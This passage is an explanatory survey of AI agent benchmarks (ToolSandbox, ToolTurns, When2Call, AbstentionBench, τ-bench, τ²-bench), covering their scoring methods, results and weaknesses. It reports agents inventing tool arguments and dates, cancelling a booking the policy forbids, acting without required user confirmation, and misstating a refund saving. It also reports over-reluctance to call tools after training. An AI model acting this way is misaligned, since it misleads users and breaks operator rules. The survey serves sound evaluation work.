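1. The cellular setting changes to on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments.
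3. After both of these, it calls the message tool with the correct arguments.
4. After that, the phone's records contain a message with the right number and roughly the right text.

The software gives each milestone a similarity between 0 and 1 with each turn of the conversation. It then looks for the best way of matching milestones to turns that respects the required order. With $m$ milestones $v_1, \ldots, v_m$, and $f(v_i)$ as the turn matched to milestone $v_i$, the score is

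$$\text{score}_{M+} = \max_f \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}(v_i, f(v_i))$$

Minefields have a score of their own, $\text{score}_{M-}$, which works the same way. If it is above zero, the whole attempt scores zero:

$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{M+} \times \mathbf{1}[\text{score}_{M-} = 0]$$

In one minefield scenario, the agent needs to calculate the time between now and another date, but the designers have removed the tool that gives the current time. The minefield is any call to the time-difference tool, because it would contain an invented value. GPT-4 made up the current time and scored zero.

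Milestones give partial credit. An agent that finds the number and turns on the service but never resends the message would score about 0.5, even though the user is no better off. An average of 73 therefore doesn't mean the agent completed 73% of its tasks.

None of the four milestones requires the agent to ask before it changes a setting. A user on a plane may have a good reason for turning off cellular service, but an agent that silently turns it back on gets full marks. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that ToolSandbox doesn't cover mandatory confirmation.

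### The 2024 results

The original results are now history, but they show a problem with testing for missing tools. These are average scores out of 100 for six of the 13 models:

| Model | Overall | Incomplete request | Phone-state dependency | Missing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 74.7 | 84.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 67.2 | 74.5 | 57.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.6 | 66.6 | 82.6 | 22.3 |
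| GPT-4 | 64.3 | 68.6 | 69.2 | 33.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.4 | 37.3 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.8 | 7.9 | 19.5 | 76.8 |

Mistral 7B has the best score in the last column because it often failed to make any tool calls, so it rarely hit a minefield. Lu and colleagues call this a side effect rather than a positive outcome. BFCL's irrelevance score has the same weakness.

GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo on tasks where one tool call depends on another, because it often made several calls at once. For example, it might turn on wifi and search the web in the same step, and the test environment always makes the search fail in that case.

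Every model had a prompt telling it not to assume values and to ask if a request was ambiguous, so the scores don't measure how often a model would ask without that instruction. Even with it, GPT-4o sometimes guessed. When a user wanted a reminder for a particular Whole Foods shop and the search returned several, GPT-4o picked the first without asking.

### How ToolTurns was built

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, November 2026) covers far more tools. It starts from an existing collection of web services on the marketplace RapidAPI. Its 2,620 problems span 1,827 tools with 11,004 endpoints (the individual operations that a tool offers).

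For each problem, the researchers sampled a set of tools, sometimes merging two sets, and included every endpoint of each tool, so the agent has to choose from an average of 26.5 endpoints. GPT-4o-mini then wrote requests that those endpoints could answer, deliberately leaving out details the agent would need, and listed two to four of the missing details as concrete values. In one problem, the user has heard that a big game is coming up and asks when it is. The withheld details are "NBA", "Los Angeles", "Lakers" and "October".

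An open model, Qwen3-32B, simulates the user. It answers the agent's questions using the withheld details. When the agent gives a final answer, the simulator writes a follow-up request based on the conversation so far. Each conversation has two follow-ups. The simulator cannot see the agent's tool calls or their results, and a second step checks its messages and rewrites the faulty ones.

The tools are partly simulated too. The software returns a stored response from the real service if it has one, and otherwise Qwen3-32B generates one. This lets the benchmark cover 1,827 tools without contacting any of them, but the results can be strange. In the basketball problem, a search for the Lakers' games returned those of the Milwaukee Bucks.

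### Scoring 7,860 requests

Each agent handles 2,620 conversations with three requests apiece, or 7,860 subtasks. A simple program marks a subtask as failed if the tools returned only descriptions of themselves, which happened in 20 of the 70,740 subtasks across nine models. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, evaluates all the others by deciding whether the agent fully met the request. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

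| Model | Requests resolved | All three resolved | Messages to the user per conversation | Final answers that give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6% | 39.8% | 0.86 | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.9% | 37.7% | 1.29 | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.5% | 36.4% | 0.92 | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.5% | 33.9% | 1.99 | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 61.0% | 29.0% | 1.78 | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 60.9% | 29.3% | 1.38 | 7.9% |
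| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0% | 25.1% | 3.05 | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.3% | 26.0% | 0.73 | 6.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% | 24.9% | 1.36 | 12.4% |

The fourth column counts messages other than final answers. It is only a rough count of questions, because some of these messages, particularly from GPT-4o-mini, were answers. Every conversation starts with an incomplete request, so we might expect at least one question in each. But GPT-5.4-mini's average of 0.73 means it sent no such message in at least 27% of its conversations. For Opus 4.8, the best model, the figure is at least 14%.

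All nine models did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request. Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the third, and GPT-4o-mini from 65.2% to 50.3%. Part of the drop may come from the judge, which is given only the tool results for the current request. If an agent correctly reuses a figure it found earlier, the judge may mark it as invented. Gholami and colleagues don't know how large this effect is.

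The basketball problem shows that models need to do more than ask for missing information. Only two of the nine models passed its first request. One of them, Gemma 4, asked which game the user meant, ignored the Bucks' games and took the date from a web search. GPT-4o-mini didn't ask and reported an unrelated playoff game. GPT-OSS-120B asked a good question but then made up three dates. The simulated user accepted them and asked about the food at one of the games.

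Opus 4.8 also asked the user, found a date and said that it could not confirm the starting time. It failed because the user's reply had requested the exact date and time, which added a requirement to the task.

A more basic problem with using ToolTurns to test whether agents ask is that the judge's instructions don't include the withheld details. If an agent guesses that "the big game" is a football match and gives a plausible date as its final answer, nothing in the judge's instructions indicates that the user meant the Lakers. The success rate therefore probably understates how much not asking hurts performance.

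A test with a definite right answer can still reward guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that operate websites while receiving images from the user's point of view. The paper reviews 78 successful attempts by four models at ambiguous requests, all of which a check of the final state would count as equally good. In 69 of them, the agent chose an item while at least two readings of the request were still possible. The user had cleared up the ambiguity first in only three.

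### Stored data in T1-Bench

The made-up tool results in ToolTurns can also cause a correct answer to fail. In one conversation, the user asked for 11:00 Central Time on 30 September in Pacific Time. The tool ignored daylight saving and returned 8:00. Opus 4.8 gave the correct time, 9:00, but the judge failed the answer because it contradicted the tool.

*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, June 2026) avoids this by running real code on stored data, so the same call always gives the same result. It has 76 tools for services such as flights, hotels and restaurants, and 525 task templates in 25 domains, 14 of which combine several services. To pass, an agent must make every reference call with the right arguments and reproduce every reference output exactly. This makes the scoring repeatable, but an agent that finds a suitable hotel through a different search can fail.

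Gemma 4 31B scored highest, passing at least one of three attempts on 61.3% of tasks and all three on 41.1%. The corresponding figures were 50.7% and 34.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 37.0% and 21.0% for GPT-5.4. The simulated user was also a Gemma 4 model, which may have made the conversations easier for Gemma agents.

T1-Bench provides less evidence than ToolTurns about how agents handle missing information. Winata and colleagues prevent the simulated user from making requests that the tools cannot fulfil, so an agent never has to say that something is impossible. The templates that deliberately require agents to resolve ambiguity combine eight or eleven services, and all 12 models scored zero on them, so it is unclear whether the ambiguity or the number of services caused the failures.

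### Declining to answer or to call a tool

Sometimes an agent should neither call a tool nor answer. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, test this by giving the model four choices: answer directly, call a tool, ask a follow-up question, or say that it cannot help. They took requests from the live part of BFCL that need outside data, which makes a direct answer always wrong. From these they made up to three versions:

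| Version of the request | Questions | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,295 | Call the tool |
| One required value removed | 1,062 | Ask for it |
| Replaced with a related request that the tool cannot fulfil | 1,295 | Say that it cannot help |

In the last version, a model with access to student records might have to recognise that they don't contain grades. This is harder than BFCL's irrelevance cases, in which the function often has nothing to do with the request.

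On a sample of 300 questions, GPT-4 Turbo made the right choice 64.3% of the time, GPT-4o 61.3% and GPT-4o-mini 54.2%. Open models did worse on the full set, and larger ones weren't consistently better. Several Qwen and xLAM models asked for missing values more than half the time but rarely said that they couldn't help. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that a model calls tools too readily.

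*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, tests the same skill without tools. It combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack a necessary fact. For example, one user asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the prescribed dose in milligrams per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. A model can pass by asking for the weight, saying it doesn't know or pointing out the problem. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model does one of these things.

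Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions. When Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were based on, abstention was 24% lower on average. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but didn't improve abstention, and sometimes reduced it. The models' reasoning often included doubts, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally detect that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so. If that is right, the problem is mostly that the models don't use this information when they answer.

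Two reasoning models are a small sample, and both are now old. The judge, a small Llama model, was also only 88% accurate.

### Needless questions

An agent that asks about everything would rarely miss a missing detail, but it would be tiresome to use. The benchmarks differ in how much a needless question costs:

| Benchmark | Cost of a needless question |
|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | None in the main score, unless the agent runs out of turns. A separate count of turns includes tool messages, so it doesn't isolate questions. |
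| ToolTurns | None in the success rate, up to a limit of ten messages per request. |
| T1-Bench | None in the pass rate, unless the agent runs out of turns. |
| AbstentionBench | Lowers precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, but not recall. |
| When2Call | The answer counts as wrong. |

ToolTurns also has an efficiency score, which Gholami and colleagues say covers both tool calls and turns. However, the judge's instructions for this score mention only tool calls, so ToolTurns, too, leaves needless questions largely unpenalised.

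When2Call's stricter rule matters because training can make a model too reluctant to call tools. When Ross and colleagues added their data to the ordinary training of a small model, its When2Call score rose from 29.7 to 48.1, but this reluctance lowered its accuracy on BFCL's live calls from 57.9% to 51.7%. A different method, which showed the model a right and a wrong choice for each request, raised the When2Call score to 51.0 and reduced the BFCL loss to 3.9 points. The same method caused no loss in a larger model.

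Several benchmarks from 2026 measure questions directly. *When and What to Ask* (2026) counts the conversations in which a model keeps asking after it has everything it needs, and *LHAW* (2026) flags questions that repeat earlier ones or concern facts already in the task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines both errors in one score, Ask-F1. If $P$ is the share of questions that address a real gap and $R$ is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, then

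$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An agent that asks about everything has high recall ($R$) but low precision ($P$), while one that asks a single good question has high precision but low recall. On coding and database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a precision of 40% and a recall of 49%, for an Ask-F1 of 44%. The number of questions varied widely between models. On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task and GPT-5.3 Codex asked 1.0.

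Most of the recent evidence suggests that agents ask too little. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, separates details an agent could find in the user's history from those only the user knows. The best agent asked for just 44.3% of the details only the user knew.

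Asking more questions wouldn't necessarily help, because agents often ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) examined 609 questions from computer-using agents. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated. In comparisons of attempts at the same task, four models did better when they asked a question and five did worse.

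Some of the questions counted in that 53% may have been useful. When a task required an action that the user wanted to review first, agents asked a question in 78% of cases, and most of these questions were requests for confirmation. The operator's rules may also require the agent to ask for confirmation, in which case the question isn't needless.

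## Customer service under a written policy: τ-bench

A customer-service agent has to work out what a customer wants and whether the operator's rules allow it. In τ-bench, the agent works for an online shop or an airline and has to apply the company's rules while talking to a simulated customer who doesn't know them. Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, released the benchmark in June 2024. (The τ, or tau, stands for tool, agent and user.)

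### How a task works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, created two domains:

| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations |
| Tools that change the database | 7 | 6 |
| Other tools | 8 | 7 |
| Tasks | 115 | 50 |
| Example of a rule | The agent can process only one return or exchange per delivered order. | The agent cannot modify a basic economy booking. |

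The researchers designed the databases, tools and policies by hand, as simplified versions of real ones. GPT-4 then wrote code that filled the databases with invented customers and orders.

The agent has the policy in its prompt and can read or change the database only through the tools. The tools enforce some of the rules. For example, they reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules without any check from the tools. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on the customer's membership tier and cabin, but the agent fills in how many bags the customer has to pay for. An agent that ignores the allowance can break the policy with a valid tool call.

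In the original version, GPT-4 plays the customer. Its instruction, hidden from the agent, describes who the customer is, what they want and what they would accept instead. GPT-4 sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The agent can take at most 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls, and the conversation ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal.

In one airline task, a customer wants to change the destination of her latest booking from Los Angeles to San Francisco or, if that isn't possible, cancel it and make a new one. The policy doesn't allow changes to her basic economy ticket, but it does allow cancellation within 24 hours of purchase, and she bought the ticket less than 24 hours ago. The agent therefore has to refuse the change and offer to cancel the booking and make a new one.

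### A return or an exchange

One retail task shows how the grading works. The simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know what each would save. The instruction adds that she is in debt, sad and very brief. A successful conversation might go like this:

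1. Mei asks for the return and the exchange together.
2. The agent looks up her order and the prices of the cheaper beds and chairs.
3. It explains that it can do only one of the two, and that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
4. She chooses the return, and the agent asks her to confirm.
5. She says yes, and the agent calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's ID and the ID of her credit card.

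The reward for the attempt is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor, a final-state check, is 1 if the database is identical to the one that the correct return would produce, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64". The software multiplies the factors, so the agent must pass both checks to get any credit.

| What the agent does | $r_{\text{action}}$ | $r_{\text{output}}$ | $r$ |
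|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the bottle and gives both amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle but mentions only the $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives both amounts but makes the exchange | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives both amounts and says it has returned the bottle, but never calls the tool | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives both amounts and returns the bottle without waiting for her to confirm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last agent processed a return without the confirmation the policy requires, and still received a full reward. Yao and colleagues give this example and warn that a full reward doesn't prove the attempt succeeded, since such a violation leaves no trace in the database.

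The check on the messages can also fail a good answer. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, runs a later version of the airline tasks with the same two checks. Its *τ²-Bench* page describes a task in which the customer downgrades five bookings and wants to know the total saving. The grader searches for "23553", so an agent that gives the more exact "$23,552.50" fails. In another attempt at this task, GPT-4o-mini made all five changes correctly but told the customer that the saving was $14,965. It scored zero, the same as an agent that did nothing. That is harsh but may be justified, since a customer could make plans based on the wrong figure.

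The final-state check accepts only one outcome per task, so Yao and colleagues wrote the customer's instructions to rule out any other. If an instruction didn't specify a payment method, the simulator might choose a gift card in one attempt and a credit card in the next, and the final databases would differ. The researchers therefore tried each instruction with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, read the trajectory, removed any ambiguity and tried again. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones the agent rarely or never solved. They acknowledge that this process may have introduced some bias, because they tuned the tasks to the behaviour of one model.

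### pass^k and pass@k

An agent that handles a request correctly once may get it wrong the next time. In an example from OpenRouter, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy booking that is more than 24 hours old and has no insurance, which the policy forbids. In one attempt, GPT-4o-mini cited the 24-hour rule and refused. In another, it cancelled the booking and promised a $208 refund.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this kind of inconsistency. It is the chance that all $k$ independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It suits code generation, because a programmer can test several candidate programs and keep one that works. An airline can't choose among attempts this way, because each attempt may change a customer's booking.

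If the software runs a task $n$ times and $c$ of the attempts succeed, the estimates are

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ is the average over tasks. The first fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes, and the second is the share that contain only failures.

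Suppose an agent attempts each of two tasks four times, solving the first every time and the second twice. Of the six possible pairs of attempts at the second task, one contains both successes and one contains both failures.

| Measure | First task (4 of 4) | Second task (2 of 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 1 | 2/4 | 0.75 |
| pass^2 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.58 |
| pass^4 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| pass@2 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.92 |

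With $k = 1$, both measures equal the ordinary success rate. As $k$ grows, pass^k falls and pass@k rises, so reporting pass@k can make an erratic agent look excellent.

A second agent solves each task three times out of four. Its pass^1 is also 0.75, but its pass^2 is 0.50 and its pass^4 is 0. If customers bring the two requests equally often, both agents satisfy the same number of them. The first agent is easier to manage, though, because the operator can send the second kind of request to a human employee, while the other agent could fail at any request.

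This is also why we can't work out pass^k from the average alone. GPT-4o solved 61% of retail tasks in 2024, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. With the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. So it must have solved a fair number of tasks almost every time and been much less reliable than its average on others.

In these experiments, the randomness of the agent's output was set to the minimum and the simulator's to the ordinary level, so most of the variation between attempts probably began with the customer's wording. A customer who phrases the same request differently should get the same outcome, so pass^k is a reasonable test of robustness. But it also counts the simulator's mistakes against the agent, more heavily as $k$ grows.

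### Results from 2024

The original scores are now history. These are the pass^1 scores of six of the 12 models, with at least three attempts per task:

| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.4% | 26.0% |

The airline tasks were much harder than the retail tasks for the best models, but not for every model. Mixtral was 43 points behind GPT-4o in retail and less than 4 points behind in airline. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that some airline tasks call for a refusal. As OpenRouter points out, an agent that immediately transfers every customer to a person also passes those tasks. Chance could also account for several points, since there are only 50 airline tasks.

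To see why GPT-4o failed, Yao and colleagues examined one attempt at each of the 115 retail tasks. The agent had failed 40 of them. In four cases, the fault was a typo or an ambiguity in the customer's instruction, which the researchers then fixed. The other 36 were the agent's own failures:

| Failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument in a tool call, or wrong or missing information for the customer | 20 | A customer wants to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter. The agent picks the wrong lamp. |
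| Wrong decision about what to do | 9 | A customer wants to exchange two items. The agent exchanges one and then can't exchange the other, because the policy allows only one exchange per order. |
| Only part of the request completed | 7 | A customer wants to correct the address on all their orders. The agent checks one order and stops. |

Only the nine wrong decisions were clearly failures to understand or follow the rules. More than half of the failures came from searching the database badly, getting a sum wrong or leaving out something the customer had asked for. So even in a benchmark with a written policy, a low retail score mostly reflected other weaknesses. Tasks also became harder as they required more changes to the database, which fits the seven cases in which the agent stopped too early.

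The simulated customer contributed to some of these failures but didn't exactly cause them. In the lamp example, it approved the agent's choice without checking the features. The customer with two items agreed to the first exchange because they didn't know it would rule out the second. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers don't know the policy either, and that the agent has to cope with this. That seems right for the exchange, because an agent that knows the rule should mention it before using up the customer's only chance.

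The researchers also looked for outright mistakes by the simulator. They read 50 failed airline attempts for the plain version and for each of three more elaborate ones, which reasoned before replying or had a second step check the reply. Simulator mistakes caused one or two of the 50 failures for each version. This is reassuring, but they didn't examine successful attempts, in which a simulator might have made the task too easy.

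### Taking away the policy

An agent that does well because it follows the policy should do much worse without it. Yao and colleagues tested this by deleting the policy from the prompt and changing nothing else.

| Model | Domain | With policy | Without policy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Retail | 61.2% | 56.8% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | Airline | 33.2% | 10.8% | 22.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Retail | 20.0% | 14.5% | 5.5 |
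| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Airline | 10.8% | 9.6% | 1.2 |

Without the policy, GPT-4o's score fell by about 7% of its original value in retail and by about two-thirds in airline. The retail rules are mostly what a sensible person would guess, and the tools enforce some of them anyway, so a model that hasn't read the rules can still complete most of the tasks it could complete with them. The airline rules are more arbitrary. Nobody could guess, for example, how many free bags a membership tier gets in a given cabin.

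A high retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows rules. The airline domain is a better test of this, but companies often report only the retail score.

Removing the policy barely lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the airline tasks. The model solved only 10.8% of them with the policy, so it was probably making little use of the document. A small drop can mean either that the rules are easy to guess or that the model ignores them, and we need the original score to tell which.

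The test has some limits. Removing the policy deprives the agent of facts as well as rules, because the policy also explains how the database is organised and which procedures to follow. An agent may charge for the wrong number of bags simply because it has never seen the allowance. The retail figure, however, probably understates how much the policy matters. Without it, an agent may stop asking customers to confirm their returns, and the grader wouldn't detect this. The models are also from 2024, and a newer one that follows the policy more closely might lose more when it is removed.

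### Retail and airline scores in 2026

Later versions of the benchmark keep both domains. τ²-bench (2025) added technical support for phone customers, and τ³-bench (2026) added a bank and spoken conversations. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, the newest version also corrects older tasks, with many of the corrections coming from an audit by Amazon. *Prefix Executability* (2026) counts 114 retail and 50 airline tasks in its standard set, one retail task fewer than in 2024.

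Scores rose quickly in retail and more slowly in airline. Less than a year after release, Sierra reported that the best models were passing 80% in retail. Inspect Evals later tested GPT-5 on the τ²-bench versions, with GPT-4.1 as the simulator, and got 82.5% in retail but 58.0% in airline. The official leaderboard listed 81.6% and 62.5%.

By September 2026, the gap had closed. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, a paper from Google DeepMind, tested five models on τ²-bench:

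| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 84.0% |

Every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 114 (retail) or 50 (airline), which suggests that each model tried each task once. If so, the margin of error is at least three points in retail and four in airline. The difference between 90% and 84% in airline is three tasks, so the table doesn't establish which of these models is best.

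Other sources give broadly similar results for retail. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 91.89% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the τ²-bench retail tasks, compared with 85.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 82.0% for GPT-5.2. Anthropic described the model's settings but didn't name the simulator. It left out the airline tasks because the maintainers had not yet fixed policy loopholes it had reported.

Anthropic's figure is an average over five attempts, so it is a pass^1 score. If there were 114 tasks, the model failed about 46 of 570 attempts. Its pass^5 could then be anywhere from about 60%, if every failure was on a different task, to about 91%, if all the failures were on the same ten tasks. An operator would care which it was, but can't tell from the average.

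Airline results depend more on who ran the test. OpenRouter uses a corrected set of tasks and always has Gemini 2.5 Flash play the customer. In its November 2026 ranking, GPT-5.1 leads with 80.0%, but the next nine entries are within about two points, so the order at the top means little. OpenRouter runs the test mainly to check whether the same model performs worse at some hosting companies than at others, not to find the most capable model.

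Princeton's *Benchmark* page reports known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. On the remaining 26, GPT-5.5 scored 79.5%, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. This is more than ten points below its score in the DeepMind table, even though removing faulty tasks should raise a good model's score. With only 26 tasks, the margin of error is around eight points, so chance could explain most of the difference. But the tasks and testing software also differed, and the simulator may have too.

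The choice of simulator can affect a score more than the choice of agent model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer. In retail, the open model GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. That 23.7-point gap is more than twice the gap between the best and worst retail scores in the DeepMind table. A τ-bench score is therefore hard to compare with any other unless both reports name the simulator and the version of the tasks.

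Airline scores have risen by more than 50 points since 2024. Part of the rise must be real, because a better simulator alone would not have brought GPT-4o to 90%. Corrections to the tasks and training on similar problems probably contributed too. Chang and colleagues trained a model, Rufus-Air, partly on public data made in the style of τ²-bench, and found no copies of the benchmark's tasks in that data. A later stage of training, on tool use in simulated environments, raised the model's retail score from 74.0% to 83.8%. The finished model scored 85.3% in retail and 84.0% in airline, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it is far behind the leading models on other tests. Training on this kind of task is legitimate, but a company whose policy looks nothing like the airline's should expect a smaller benefit from it.

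On its *𝜏-knowledge* page, which introduces a harder test, Sierra says that leading models now routinely exceed 80% in retail and airline, which agrees with results from elsewhere. Sierra sells agents for the same work, so it benefits from a benchmark on which ordinary models look unreliable. The tasks and code are public, and outsiders have run and corrected them, so this conflict of interest calls for more caution about Sierra's descriptions than about the scores. For example, its claim that τ-bench is the "de facto standard" for its field is partly advertising.

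### Customers with bad ideas

The simulated customers in τ-bench know what they want, and what they want usually leads to the right outcome once the agent has explained the rules. Wu and colleagues tested what happens when the customer also has a mistaken idea about how to solve the problem. For instance, the customer might believe that an upgrade to business class would sort everything out. The researchers added such a belief to each hidden instruction, without changing the correct outcome. They told the simulator to accept the agent's advice if the agent disagreed, so a single objection should have been enough. The scores below are averages over retail, airline and technical support:

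| Model | Original tasks | With a bad suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.6% | 53.8% |

The models score similarly on the original tasks but differ widely on the altered ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which has the highest score on the original tasks, is 12 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on the altered ones. Performance fell further when the customer demanded a detailed explanation before giving up the idea.

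Some of the lost points are debatable. If a customer suggests an upgrade, hears the price and agrees to pay, an agent that books it has arguably done its job, but it will fail the final-state check. Still, cases like this are unlikely to explain a drop of 20 points or more for four of the five models. A human clerk would often ask why the customer wanted the upgrade and point out that it wouldn't help.

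## Guiding a user who also acts: τ²-bench

An airline agent can change a booking itself once it knows what the customer wants, but a tech support agent can't switch off airplane mode on a customer's phone. If that setting has left the customer without a signal, the agent has to find out what the phone shows, work out the fault and talk the customer through the repair.

With *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues added a telecom domain to the existing retail and airline ones in June 2025 to test this. They call the set-up dual control because both the agent and the simulated user can act on a shared environment. In the two older domains, the simulated user can only talk.

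### A phone the agent cannot touch

The agent works for a phone company with four customers, nine lines and five plans. The agent has 13 tools for jobs such as looking up an account or enabling roaming. The simulated user has a simulated phone with 30 tools, half for reading its status and half for changing it. The policy describes what the user can do on the phone and how to diagnose common faults.

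Some repairs require both the agent and the user to act. If the company has suspended a line over an unpaid bill, the agent sends a payment request and the user pays the bill. The agent then checks that the bill is paid and lifts the suspension, and the user restarts the phone.

The simulator's instructions tell it to use a tool only when the agent asks, and to refuse if the agent asks for several actions at once. The agent never sees the results of the user's tools, so it learns only what the user reports.

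Barres and colleagues describe this setup as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a standard model in which each action moves a system from one state to another. The process here is partially observable because neither the agent nor the user sees the whole state, and decentralised because each chooses its own actions. The model has seven elements, and a subscript $i$ marks the two that differ between the agent and the user.

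| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{M}$, messages | What the two can write to each other | The agent asks whether airplane mode is on. |
| $\mathcal{S}$, states | Both databases and the history so far | The company's records, the phone's settings and the conversation |
| $\mathcal{A}_i$, actions | The messages and tool calls open to each party | The user switches airplane mode off. |
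| $\mathcal{O}_i$, observations | What each party gets to see | The user sees a notice that airplane mode is off. |
| $\mathcal{T}$, transitions | How an action changes the state and what a party then sees | The agent enables roaming, and the line's record changes. |
| $\mathcal{R}$, reward | A score from 0 to 1 for the state | The phone's mobile data works again. |
| $\mathcal{U}$, instructions | The user's scenario and the agent's policy | The user's phone has shown "No Service" for hours. |

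### Building tasks from faults

The researchers wrote the retail and airline tasks one at a time. For telecom, they wrote a set of small faults and had a program combine them. Each fault has three kinds of function:

- **Initialisation functions** create the fault, for example by turning airplane mode on.
- **Solution functions** are the tool calls that repair it, by the agent or the user.
- **Assertion functions** state what must be true at the end, such as the phone having service.

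The faults fall into 15 groups, and faults that exclude each other share a group. To make a task, the program takes at most one fault from each of several groups and joins their functions. It then checks that the full solution satisfies every assertion and that the task remains unsolved until the last repair. This guarantees that each task has a solution and that every fault in it must be repaired.

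The method produced 2,285 tasks. τ²-bench uses a sample of 114, balanced across three complaints (no service, bad mobile data, and picture messages that won't send) and across the number of faults, from two to nine. Of these 114 tasks, 72 contain four faults or fewer and 18 contain seven or more.

### One phone with two faults

In one of the simpler tasks, the user is John Smith, whose phone shows "No Service". The program has turned on airplane mode and unseated the SIM card. The solution has two steps, both of them the user's, and the only assertion is that the phone ends up connected. One successful conversation went like this:

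1. The agent asks for John's details and finds his account.
2. It asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars. John runs a check, which lists airplane mode as on and the SIM card as invalid. He reports the airplane mode and the missing signal but not the SIM card.
3. The agent asks him to turn airplane mode off. He does, and there is still no signal.
4. It asks about the SIM card, and he says the phone doesn't recognise it.
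5. It asks him to take the card out and put it back. The phone then shows a full signal.

John's omission in step 2 was reasonable, since the agent hadn't asked about the SIM card. But it left the agent aware of only one of the two faults the phone had already displayed. This can't happen when the agent reads the phone's status itself.

Telecom tasks use only the assertions for grading, so an agent may make the repairs in any order. It could also have John turn off Wi-Fi calling for no reason and still pass.

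### Reasoning and communication

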